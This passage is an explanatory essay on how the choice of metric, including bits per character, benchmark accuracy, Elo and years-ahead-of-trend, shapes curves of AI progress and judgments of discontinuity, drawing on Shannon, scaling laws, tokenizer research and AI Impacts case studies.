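# Choosing a metric for AI progress: bits per character and the shape of capability trends

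## Progress curves, metrics and what counts as a jump

A progress curve is a graph of how well AI systems perform as they become newer, larger or more expensive to build. Each dot represents one system. The horizontal axis shows the system's release date, its size or the amount of computation its developers used to train it. The vertical axis shows its score on a metric, which is a rule for turning the system's behaviour into a number. Researchers, companies and governments use these graphs to judge whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, and whether new abilities will come with any warning. Their conclusions often conflict. The same models can improve steadily on one metric and suddenly on another, even when both graphs are correct, so a claim about the pace of AI depends partly on which metric deserves trust.

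Most of these systems are language models, which read and write text as tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, and a program called a tokenizer divides the text into them. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. To test how well it predicts, researchers run it on text that was not in its training data and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of one bit, 1/4 gives two, and 1/1024 gives ten. The average penalty per token is the model's loss, and lower is better. Bits per character is a similar measure that divides the total penalty in bits by the number of characters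 instead of the number of tokens.

Loss falls in a fairly regular way as developers spend more on training. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to existing models, that relates performance to model size, training data or computing power. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the form L = A·C^(−α), where C is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better hardware and algorithms, and A and α are constants, with α between 0 and 1. Because text is partly unpredictable, L includes only the loss that a better model could remove. Multiplying C by a given factor always shrinks L by the same proportion. With the exponent from the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used fit from 2022, halving L takes roughly 90 times the computing power.

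Hardly anyone wants low loss for its own sake, so people most often quote a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical benchmark might hold 300 mathematics problems and report the percentage a model solves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that benchmark scores generally follow a rough S-shape against both computing power and time, staying flat while the tasks are too hard, then rising, then flattening near the ceiling. The scaling law for loss has no such middle stretch, so the same models follow differently shaped curves on the two most common metrics.

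The shape of a progress curve also depends on its horizontal axis. Fogelson and colleagues derive a curve for benchmark accuracy from the scaling law. It rises very gradually when plotted against computing power, but forms a much more abrupt S when plotted against the logarithm of computing power. Developers have historically increased training computation exponentially, so a graph of accuracy over time looks more like the logarithmic version.

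### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

People who argue over whether AI progress is discontinuous may mean a mathematical break, a steep rise, or an advance far above the earlier trend.

A curve has a mathematical break where its value jumps from one level to another without passing through the values in between. Nobody can observe such a break directly in data on AI, because each model provides only a single point on the curve. Suppose a developer trains one model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and another with ten billion, and only the larger one can do long multiplication. Both a smooth curve and a sudden step would fit these two results. Training a third model with three billion parameters would only divide the gap into two smaller ones. Benchmark scores also always move in steps in a trivial sense, because a benchmark of 300 problems has only 301 possible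 results.

Theories therefore either assume breaks of this kind or leave them out. Fogelson and colleagues require performance to be a differentiable function of computing power, on the grounds that even sharp jumps are smooth transitions. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) describes sharp change as arising only in an idealised limit. Any finite model's performance varies smoothly with the conditions of the task, but as models grow without bound, their curves approach a limiting curve that changes sharply near some critical condition.

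An emergent ability is one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and whose arrival nobody predicted from the smaller ones. It is usually pictured as a steep rise in performance, from almost nothing to good over a short range of scale. But the steepness depends on the series of models, the distribution of tasks and the scoring function, and Zhao makes all three part of the definition of the ability. In one of his examples, an underlying score z grows gradually with scale s, as z = a·log s + b, while the test reports only whether z exceeds a pass mark. The reported result flips from 0 to 1 at a single point, even though z is still growing gradually there. Whether a range looks short also depends on the axis, since a tenfold increase in size takes up one tick on a logarithmic axis and most of the width of an ordinary one.

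An advance far above the earlier trend is a different kind of jump, because it is judged against what earlier systems gave people reason to expect. The research group AI Impacts calls this a "discontinuity" in its studies of technological history, and measures its size by the number of years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. A steep curve may therefore have no discontinuities if progress was always that steep, and a small gain can be a large discontinuity if earlier progress was very slow.

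Whether a curve is smooth and whether it is predictable are separate questions. A staircase with equal steps has a mathematical break at every step, but after a few steps anyone can forecast the next. A smooth S-curve has no breaks, yet a forecaster who has seen only its flat left end has little basis for predicting when it will rise or where it will level off. Someone who wants warning of a new ability mostly cares about predictability, which smoothness alone does not guarantee.

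### One chess player, several curves

The Elo rating system in chess converts rating differences into chances of winning. Ignoring draws, a player with rating S_A beats a player with rating S_B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)). For example, a player might start 800 points below a rival and gain 200 points a year while the rival's rating stays the same.

| Year | Rating relative to rival | Chance of winning a game | Odds of winning |
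|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% | 1 to 100 |
| 1 | −600 | 3% | 1 to 32 |
| 2 | −400 | 9% | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | −200 | 24% | 1 to 3.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | +200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 6 | +400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

The rating rises in a straight line. The win rate looks like a breakthrough because it gains only 8 percentage points over the first two years, then 26 in year four and another 26 in year five. The odds grow exponentially, by a factor of about 3.2 every year. A spectator who cares only about which player is stronger sees no change for three years and then a reversal. All four measures describe the same player over the same period, and anyone with the formula can compute each column from any other.

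Whether the player beat the earlier trend also depends on which column we use. In year four, the rating rose by exactly one year's worth of progress at the earlier rate. The win rate rose by an average of just under 8 points a year over the first three years, then by more than three times that in year four.

Computer chess improved fairly steadily for decades, but the public paid far more attention to the moment a program beat the world champion. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) uses the rating of the best program at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, from a list that the Swedish Chess Computer Association compiles by playing programs against one another on standard hardware. Assuming a linear trend in Elo, it finds no discontinuity equal to ten or more years' worth of progress. The only irregularity it singles out is a jump of about four years' worth in 2008, when the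 association seems to have introduced faster hardware and a strong new program at the same time. (It takes the ratings from Wikipedia without verifying them.) IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, during this period, and the press covered the match heavily. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play.

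### Order and spacing

Every numerical column in the table puts the years in the same order, but the gaps between scores differ, and those gaps determine the shape of the curve. Any increasing transformation, such as taking the logarithm or square root of positive scores, keeps the ranking of the models but can change the curve's shape.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which studies how to predict a model's missing benchmark scores from known ones, tries several such transformations on scores from 0 to 100. Taking log(s + 1) stretches the low end, so a climb from 1 to 9 counts as much as one from 9 to 49. The logit, log(s/(100 − s)), stretches both ends, so a climb from 90 to 99 counts slightly more than one from 50 to 90. In the chess table, applying the logit to the win rate gives the rating difference, up to a constant factor.

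The same study tries replacing scores with ranks, which discards the distances between scores. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains why ranks would make a terrible vertical axis for a graph of progress. Suppose all other companies give up and one is holding back a much stronger model. If it releases that model in six months, the top rank rises by one. If it instead releases a hundred small upgrades on the way to the same model, the graph shows an unprecedented burst of progress.

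The standard vocabulary for this comes from Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Stevens classified scales by the transformations that lead from one legitimate version of a scale to another, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains. On an ordinal scale, any increasing transformation is legitimate, so only the order of the values is meaningful. An interval scale allows only transformations of the form ax + b with a positive, which change the unit and the zero point. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale. Converting to Fahrenheit changes the numbers, but the step from 10 to 20 °C still equals the step from 20 to 30 °C. "Twice as hot" requires a true zero, which Kelvin has but Celsius lacks, and Lewis points out that claims such as "ten times better" require the same of a scale of AI capability.

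Averages are also unreliable on an ordinal scale, because rescaling the scores can change which model has the higher average. Suppose one model scores 10 and 90 on two benchmarks and another scores 45 on both. The first model has the higher average, 50 against 45. If we take the square root of each score before averaging, the second model is ahead, at about 6.7 against 6.3. If both versions of the scores are equally legitimate, there is no fact about which model is better on average.

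Whether AI is accelerating, or whether a new model was a big leap, are questions about the spacing between scores, and Lewis argues that answering them requires an interval scale. Ordinary benchmarks do not obviously provide one. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) accepts them for rough rankings and milestones but distrusts nearly all conclusions drawn from the slope. Designers who choose many tasks from a narrow band of difficulty stretch that part of the scale. Her example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points there means 60 more problems solved, which could reflect a real advance in mathematics or a single new skill that unlocked 60 similar problems. She doubts that even the ranking of models is reliable, because one model can solve more of the easier problems while another solves more of the hardest, and the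 mix of problems then determines which scores higher.

Part of the explanation is what the metrics are used for. Fogelson and colleagues observe that researchers often pick a metric because it ranks models correctly, and that typically nobody requires the distances between scores to be meaningful.

Elo points have a better claim than most units to a fixed meaning, because if Elo's model of the game holds, 200 extra points multiply the odds of winning by the same factor against any opponent. Lewis grants this for games, where being good is nearly the same as winning, though he notes that the best chess engines never lose to humans and that people might still hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess. The case is weaker outside games. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a dispute over whether the ability scores that statisticians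 infer from test results are interval scales. Some researchers defend them as such, and others reply that any increasing transformation of the scores gives an equally valid model.

There may also be more than one good answer, depending on who is asking. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right more often within that interval. Her metric stops at 100%, so over time she notices less and less difference between the most expensive models and cheaper ones. Her colleague wants the agent to carry out the longest task it can at a tolerable error rate. Task length has no upper limit, so he keeps seeing gains from larger models. Both have sensible reasons for their choice of metric, but they would draw different graphs of the same agents. Which spacing, if any, is right, and for what purpose?

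## How bits per character is computed

Bits per character measures compression, so the unit has a meaning outside any benchmark. Any program that predicts text can also compress it, and its score is the length of the compressed file in binary digits (bits) divided by the number of characters in the text. On the same text, a fall from 1.0 to 0.9 saves as many bits as a fall from 0.9 to 0.8, and a score of zero means an empty file. With equal intervals and a true zero, bits per character is a ratio scale in Stevens's terms, though equal savings in bits may not correspond to equal gains in ability.

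### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon tried to estimate the entropy of English, which is the average number of binary digits (bits) per letter that the most efficient possible encoding would need. He began with tables of letter frequencies. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would take log2 26, or about 4.70 bits. Accounting for how often each letter occurs lowers the figure to 4.14. Knowing the previous letter lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two lowers it to about 3.3. Tables for longer sequences did not exist, so Shannon turned to people, who know many of these patterns from using the language.

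Shannon's subjects guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, with the space counted as a 27th symbol. In one version, the subject kept guessing each symbol until he got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. On a passage of 102 symbols, the subject was right on the first guess 79 times and on the second 8 times. Only 8 symbols took more than five guesses.

The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage. An identical twin who always guessed as the subject would could recover the text from the list alone. Where the number is 1, his first guess is right, and where it is 5, he makes five guesses and keeps the fifth. The list is much easier to compress than the passage because it consists mostly of ones.

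Shannon used this to put bounds on the entropy H. If p_k is the share of letters that the subject finds on exactly the k-th guess, then

Σ k(p_k − p_(k+1)) log2 k ≤ H ≤ −Σ p_k log2 p_k

The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to encode the guess numbers according to how often each one occurs. Shannon drew his main samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject could see the 100 preceding letters, his first guess was right 80 times out of 100. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) reports the resulting bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Shannon spoke of roughly one bit per letter.

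The gap is wide partly because the number of guesses doesn't record how confident the guesser was. A subject who is 99% sure of the next letter and one who is 40% sure both produce a 1 if their first guess is right. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* shows the effect of this loss by having a compression program play the game, because the program's real performance is easy to measure. On Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the program needed 2.06 bits per character, while the bounds computed from its guesses were 1.42 and 2.45. Liu adds that the lower bound holds only for an ideal guesser. On a text that strictly alternates between 0 and 1, which has zero entropy, a subject who always guesses the wrong digit first would produce a "lower bound" of 2 bits.

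Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets. Their subjects spread their whole capital over the 27 symbols, and the stake on the correct symbol paid back 27 times its value. If the capital grows from 1 to S_n after n symbols, the entropy estimate is log2 27 − (1/n) log2 S_n. A subject who stakes a fraction b on the correct symbol multiplies his capital by 27b, so the estimate is the average over all n symbols of log2 27 − log2(27b) = −log2 b. A language model's loss on each symbol has the same form, with the probability it gave the correct symbol in place of b. According to Liu, the game gave an upper bound of 1.3 bits per symbol.

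### Why a predictor is a compressor

Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress a text into a file, representing the whole text as a single number between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the full interval and divides it among the possible first tokens, giving each a piece as wide as its probability. It keeps the actual first token's piece, divides that among the possible second tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and continues to the end of the text. If the model gave the first three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the interval is 1/64 wide after those three tokens.

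The file then needs only enough binary digits to identify a number inside the final interval. For an interval of width w, this takes about −log2 w digits, plus at most two. The width is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so −log2 w is the sum of −log2 p over the tokens, and each token adds −log2 p bits to the file. In the example, the three tokens add 1, 2 and 3 bits. The two extra digits are added only once per text, so they are negligible for anything longer than a few sentences.

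To decompress the file, a second computer, corresponding to Shannon's identical twin, runs the same model. It divides the interval in the same way and finds which piece contains the number. That piece identifies the first token, which the model then uses as context for decoding the second. Researchers rarely produce the file, because they can calculate its length by adding up the penalties. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) defines bits per byte as the number of bits a model needs for each byte of a text under arithmetic coding.

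The file does not contain the model, so both computers must already have a copy. In the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia, the size of the decompression program counts towards the result, including the weights of any neural network. A language model's score in bits per character normally excludes the size of the model. A huge model may therefore have an excellent score even if it takes up far more disk space than it saves by compressing a short text.

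### From loss per token to bits per byte

Suppose a text has T tokens, C characters and B bytes, and a model's average loss on it is ℓ per token. Developers usually compute the loss with natural logarithms, which gives a result in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. The total cost of the text in bits is therefore Tℓ/ln 2, and the other measures follow:

- bits per character = Tℓ / (C ln 2)
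- bits per byte = Tℓ / (B ln 2)
- perplexity = e^ℓ

Perplexity expresses the loss per token as the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity, divided by the average number of bytes per token, gives bits per byte. Multiplying that by the average number of bytes per character gives bits per character. For English the two measures are nearly equal, because almost every character takes one byte. Liu counts 997,520,891 characters in the Hutter Prize's billion bytes of text.

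Two models with different tokenizers might read the same text of 18,000 bytes as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Bytes per token | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 1.6 nats |
| Total loss | 8,000 nats | 8,000 nats |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Bits per byte | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Model B looks much better on perplexity only because it divides the same total number of bits among more tokens, so the compressed files would be equally long.

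The effect is large enough to reverse comparisons between models. Taylor and McCoy ran 18 models on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and converted every perplexity to the token count of Llama 3's tokenizer. Mixtral's tokenizer produced 13.8% more tokens than Llama's, and the correction raised the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B from 4.10 to 4.99. The correction also raised the perplexity of Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 9.80 to 10.63, which moved it from below Llama 3.2 1B, at 10.20, to above it. Dividing the total loss by bytes or characters would have given the same order as the correction, since all the models were tested on the same text.

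The conversion requires the actual ratio of characters to tokens in the text being measured. Rounding that ratio can change the result by more than the difference between two generations of models. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token and calls it consistent with Shannon's one bit per character, on the grounds that modern tokenizers average three to four characters per token. That loss equals 1.23 bits per character at three characters per token and 0.92 at four. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured an average of 4.79 characters per token for one tokenizer on web text, and at that ratio the same loss would be 0.77 bits per character.

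Researchers should also add up the bits and bytes of all documents before dividing. If a model needs 200 bits to encode a 100-byte document and 720 bits to encode a 900-byte one, the corpus takes 0.92 bits per byte, whereas the average of the two documents' scores is 1.4. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) points out that averaging the documents' scores also gives short documents extra weight, so the best possible score no longer goes to the model with the true probabilities.

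### How low can the score go?

Even a perfect predictor would pay something, because a writer's next word is partly a free choice. If text follows a true distribution P and a model predicts with a distribution Q, the model's expected cost is

H(P) + D(P‖Q)

where H(P) is the entropy of the text and D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits that the model wastes by having the wrong probabilities. The divergence is never negative, so a model's expected cost is an upper bound on the entropy floor. Better models have pushed this bound down over the decades. Most of the later figures below come from Liu's survey.

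| Estimate | Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | Guessing | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King, 1978 | Betting | at most 1.3 |
| Brown and colleagues, 1992 | Statistics of three-word sequences | at most 1.75 |
| Grassberger, 2002 | Compression, extrapolated | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Chinchilla scaling law, 2022 | Language models, extrapolated | 0.54 |
| nncp, 2023 | Compression with a small neural network | at most 0.86 |
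| Hutter Prize winner, 2024 | Compression, program included | at most 0.90 |

The table mixes different kinds of text. Shannon used only 26 letters and a space, while the Hutter Prize file is full of formatting code and timestamps. The Chinchilla figure is a loss that no model has reached. The fitted formula predicts it for an infinitely large model with infinite data. It is 1.69 nats per token, which Liu converts to bits per character using 4.5 characters per token.

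Lower bounds are much harder to obtain than upper bounds. Liu gives the example of a long run of digits that looks random but comes from deep in the decimal expansion of π. A short program could generate it, so its real information content is close to zero, but no general procedure can prove that a given description is the shortest. Every estimate of the floor from below relies on an assumption about the source of the text or on extrapolating a curve beyond the data.

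Bits per character may not even have a single positive floor for long texts. Shannon took his data to suggest that entropy levels off once a reader knows about 100 preceding characters. Scheibner and colleagues tested four language models on his guessing game with contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. At 100 characters, the models' bits per character fell within Shannon's bounds. On web text, the figure kept declining slowly up to 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which makes it less likely that the decline is a quirk of one model. The decline is compatible with an old conjecture that bits per character eventually falls to zero, although it is much slower than the short-range data had implied. On poetry, the figure did seem to reach a plateau.

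### What the floor does to the shape of the curve

Suppose the floor is 0.6 bits per character, a model starts at 1.0, and every tenfold increase in training compute reduces the gap between its score and the floor by a fifth. After k such increases, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8^k. The table also shows the same scores after subtracting each of two wrong guesses at the floor.

| Relative compute | Bits per character | Above 0.6 (true floor) | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
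|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The raw score flattens even when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the score by 0.08 bits and the last by only 0.04. On a linear axis, the curve flattens far more sharply. If we subtract the true floor from the score and take the logarithm of the remainder, the points lie on a straight line against log compute. Chinchilla's exponent would give a steeper line, with each tenfold increase removing about 30% of the remainder.

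The line is straight only if the floor is right. With a floor of 0.7, the remainder shrinks by 27% at the first step and 39% at the last, so progress appears to speed up. With a floor of 0.5, the same scores give reductions of 16% at the first step and 13% at the last, so progress appears to slow down. Someone who sees acceleration in such a graph should first check how its author chose the floor.

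In practice, researchers estimate the floor and the rate of progress together. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) fits the formula L = E + A·M^(−α) + B·V^(−β), where L is the loss in bits per byte, M is the training compute per token, V is the number of bytes of training text and E is the floor. All five constants are estimated from the same set of training runs, so errors in the other constants can offset an error in E and make it hard to detect. This risk is greatest when even the best model's loss is still far above the floor.

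The difference between a model's score and the floor also indicates how much text a judge would need to tell whether a human or the model wrote it. If the judge knew exactly how probable each character was under both hypotheses, each character of human text would add, on average, that difference in bits of evidence. Reaching odds of ten to one takes log2 10, or about 3.3 bits. Following an argument that Liu sets out, the judge would need about 8 characters for the starting model in the table and about 20 for the final one. Measured by the number of characters needed, the same progress is an exponential curve that rises by a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. Liu's rough estimate from an online guessing game is that real judges need 5 to 14 times as much text.

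### Corpus, context and language

A score in bits per character depends on both the model and the text. Shannon noticed that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess than ordinary literary prose. Scheibner and colleagues found that one language model scored considerably more bits per character on poems than on web pages or Wikipedia. They could not tell whether this was due to the nature of poetry or the mix of texts the model was trained on. If a model improves mainly at computer code, its score on a test corpus of novels may hardly change.

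Leakage is a more serious problem, because a model trained on the test text can partly reproduce it from memory. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest in the spring of 2026, entrants had ten minutes on eight processors to train a model that would fit, with its code, into 16 megabytes. The winner was the model with the lowest bits per byte on a set of web pages. The best verified score was 1.058. Another 48 submissions had claimed scores below 0.9, but Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded them from their analysis because they suspected that the test data had leaked. Testers can guard against leakage by using text written after the model's training ended, which is why Scheibner and colleagues included dated BBC news articles.

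The score also depends on how much context the model has for each prediction, even when the model and the text stay the same. The simplest way to score a long text is to cut it into separate blocks of, for example, 1,024 tokens. The model then predicts the first tokens of each block with almost no context, and has about 512 tokens of context on average. Contestants in Parameter Golf switched to a sliding window, which moves forward 64 tokens at a time and gives each scored token 960 tokens of preceding text. This lowered the score by 0.032 without any change to the model, but took sixteen times as much computation. The reduction was equal to about a fifth of the total verified improvement over the six-week contest, which was 0.166, from 1.224 to 1.058.

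The amount of context can also affect when a curve flattens. Scheibner and colleagues followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training. Its predictions with little context soon neared their final quality, while those with long contexts improved much more slowly. A test on short snippets would have shown this model levelling off while it was still learning to use the earlier parts of a document.

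Comparisons between languages are harder still, because the denominator depends on the writing system. Even Shannon's figures for English depend on whether spaces count as characters. Spaces are so predictable that they add almost no bits, but counting them raises the average from 4.5 characters per word to 5.5, which lowers the bits per character by about 18%. The differences between scripts are larger. In UTF-8, the usual way to store text, a basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Khmer character typically takes three. Chinese expresses the same content in far fewer characters than English.

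*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tests how much this matters with 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages. The training texts were translations of one another. Chinese consistently ranked last in both bits per byte and bits per character. The rank correlation between a language's score in bits per byte and the number of bytes it needs for the same content was −0.94, so models tended to appear better in languages with longer files. The study recommends comparing the total loss on sentences with the same meaning, without dividing by anything. That total showed no significant correlation with the number of bytes, characters or tokens.

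### The tokenizer's head start

Schaeffer and Koyejo show that the tokenizer affects a model's score in bits per byte, even though it cannot change the number of bytes in the text. Because the byte count is fixed, researchers often describe the metric as independent of the tokenizer within one language. Paudel and Sheshappanavar do so, as do many of the papers that Schaeffer and Koyejo quote.

They consider models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each token costs log2 V bits, so

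bits per byte = (tokens per byte) × log2 V

A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, so a text needs fewer of them, but each token takes more bits because there are more to choose from. If the vocabulary is just the 256 possible bytes, an untrained model scores exactly 8. On a large sample of English web pages, the score falls to a minimum of 3.24 with a vocabulary of 24,114 tokens, where each token takes 14.6 bits and covers about 4.5 bytes. With a vocabulary of about a million tokens, it rises back to 3.93. Untrained models with different tokenizers can therefore get different scores, although none of them has been trained on English.

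An untrained model can score below 8 bits per byte because its tokenizer has already learned from data. The usual method for building a tokenizer, byte pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common words end up as single tokens, so a model that picks tokens at random will produce "the" far more often than "xqz". A tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of two or three bytes learns nothing from data, and untrained models that use one always score 8 bits per byte. The vocabulary size that gives the lowest score varies with the text, from 504 tokens for Hindi to about 117,000 for Russian. For Chinese, the score was still falling when the test stopped at a vocabulary of about a million.

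One might hope for a better metric without this flaw, but Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that it would have to give up something else. They list three properties that anyone would want:

- **Only the truth scores best.** For any given tokenizer, the true probabilities get a better expected score than any other predictions.
- **Same predictions, same score.** Two systems that give every text the same probability get the same score, however they divide it into tokens.
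- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score under every tokenizer.

Their theorem states that no metric can have all three properties if there are two lossless tokenizers whose untrained models make different predictions. (A tokenizer is lossless if the original text can always be recovered from its tokens.)

To prove this, call the two untrained systems A and B, and suppose that the text follows A's probabilities. Because A's tokenizer is lossless, another model could use it and make the same predictions as B. That model's probabilities are wrong for this text, so A must score better than it if only the true probabilities get the best score. The model must also get the same score as B, since their predictions are the same. A therefore scores better than B, and the untrained models do not tie.

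The formal version uses slightly different untrained models from those in the experiment. A model that picks tokens at random gives some probability to sequences that its own tokenizer would never produce, such as "t", "h", "e" in place of "the". The theorem applies to models that give such sequences no probability. The proof only requires that these models make different predictions, and for typical tokenizers they do.

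Bits per byte keeps the first two properties but not the tie. It therefore still correctly shows which system encodes a text in fewer bits, and the theorem does not affect comparisons between models that share a tokenizer. But the theorem does mean that not every difference in bits per byte can be read as a difference in what the neural networks have learned.

Trained models keep only part of this head start. In Parameter Golf, the baseline had a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens that covered about 2.4 bytes each, and many later entries used 8,192 tokens that covered about 3.7. By the formula above, untrained models with these tokenizers would score about 4.2 and 3.5, a difference of 0.65 bits per byte. After training, the baseline and the best verified entry differed by only 0.17. The larger vocabulary mostly provides common letter sequences, which a network with the smaller vocabulary can quickly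 learn. With perfect predictions, both systems would reach the same minimum score.

Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score makes the untrained models tie, but it can make equally good trained models look different. Suppose two trained systems both score 0.64, one with the vocabulary of 24,114 tokens and the other with the vocabulary of about a million. After the subtraction, their improvements are 2.60 and 3.29 bits, so the second appears far better although the compressed files are equally long. A related metric, which is used in practice, subtracts the loss of a model that knows only how frequent each token is. Its proponents had defended it by citing a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that nearly all of this correlation came from mixing small models with large ones, which differ on any metric. Once they removed the effect of model size, the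 correlation fell to 0.057, and the two metrics led to different choices of vocabulary for the same models.

Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3, so a graph of bits per byte over several years includes whatever developers gained by building better tokenizers. That is appropriate if the graph is meant to track how well whole systems predict text, since the tokenizer is part of the system. To isolate improvements in the network or its training, researchers would have to hold the tokenizer fixed, which is possible in an experiment but not with a historical series of released models.

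## Was GPT-3 a jump? Measuring a new model against the earlier trend

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It had about a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and could do many tasks, including some arithmetic, after seeing a few examples in its prompt. To many users, the change seemed abrupt. But on a graph of how well models predict text, GPT-3 was only slightly ahead of the line through the earlier models. Deciding whether it was a jump requires a metric, a trend line for the earlier models and a unit for the distance between that line and the new result.

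### Years of progress at the earlier rate

AI Impacts' unit is years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the full calculation, which also subtracts the time that actually passed:

years ahead = (new value − previous value) / (earlier rate per year) − (years since the previous value)

Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 units, and reached 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, so the advance is 95 years ahead of the trend. If the earlier trend was exponential, the same calculation works on the logarithms of the values.

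The result depends heavily on how the researchers draw the earlier trend. They treated trends as linear or exponential unless the data very clearly showed something else. They calculated the average rate from the first and last points of a period they chose, without fitting a line to the points between. One surprising advance did not change their estimate of the normal rate, but after two in a row they usually started a new, faster trend. If a technology stagnates for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, their formula gives a jump of zero.

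AI Impacts calls an advance of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. A researcher also judged whether each advance was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. When the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new point can be far from the best guess without being surprising.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 case studies, from bridges to book production. Twenty of the trends contained at least one advance that was ten or more years ahead of the earlier trend, and 15 contained a large one. The researchers counted 88 such advances, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. Only ten events produced an advance that was both large and robust. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of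 its trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead.

These totals do not show how often technology jumps in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions from friends, online questions and a public bounty, and found some by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a discontinuity and had easy-to-find data. They left out metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street. AI Impacts calls its results a "loose upper bound" on how frequent discontinuities are in similar trends, and warns that the collection probably contains many minor errors.

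The case studies also show how much the size of a jump depends on the choice of metric and curve. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosives more cost-effective. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest one still standing. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which eventually steepens faster than any exponential.

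Metrics close to a product's purpose jumped less often. AI Impacts classified 16 of its trends as features of products, such as the size of ships, which are desirable but far from the whole point. Thirteen of these contained an advance of ten years or more, and 11 contained a large one. Six other trends approximated what a product was for, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. Two of those contained an advance of ten years or more, and none contained a large one. Six trends are too few to establish a rule, especially since the researchers chose them because they seemed likely to jump.

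The investigation's only AI case besides chess is AlexNet, a neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012 and persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend on the share of images labelled incorrectly, and also on the logarithm and the inverse of that share. That trend was based on only two years of competition data. Ten years is also a hard threshold to reach on a metric with a limit. If an error rate of 20% is falling by 4 points a year, it would reach zero in five years, so even a perfect system that arrived next year would be only four years ahead.

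### Two years ahead and 46 years ahead

A language model can be slightly ahead of the trend on one metric and far ahead on another. In an invented example, developers release one model a year and test each one on a text corpus and a set of 1,000 tasks.

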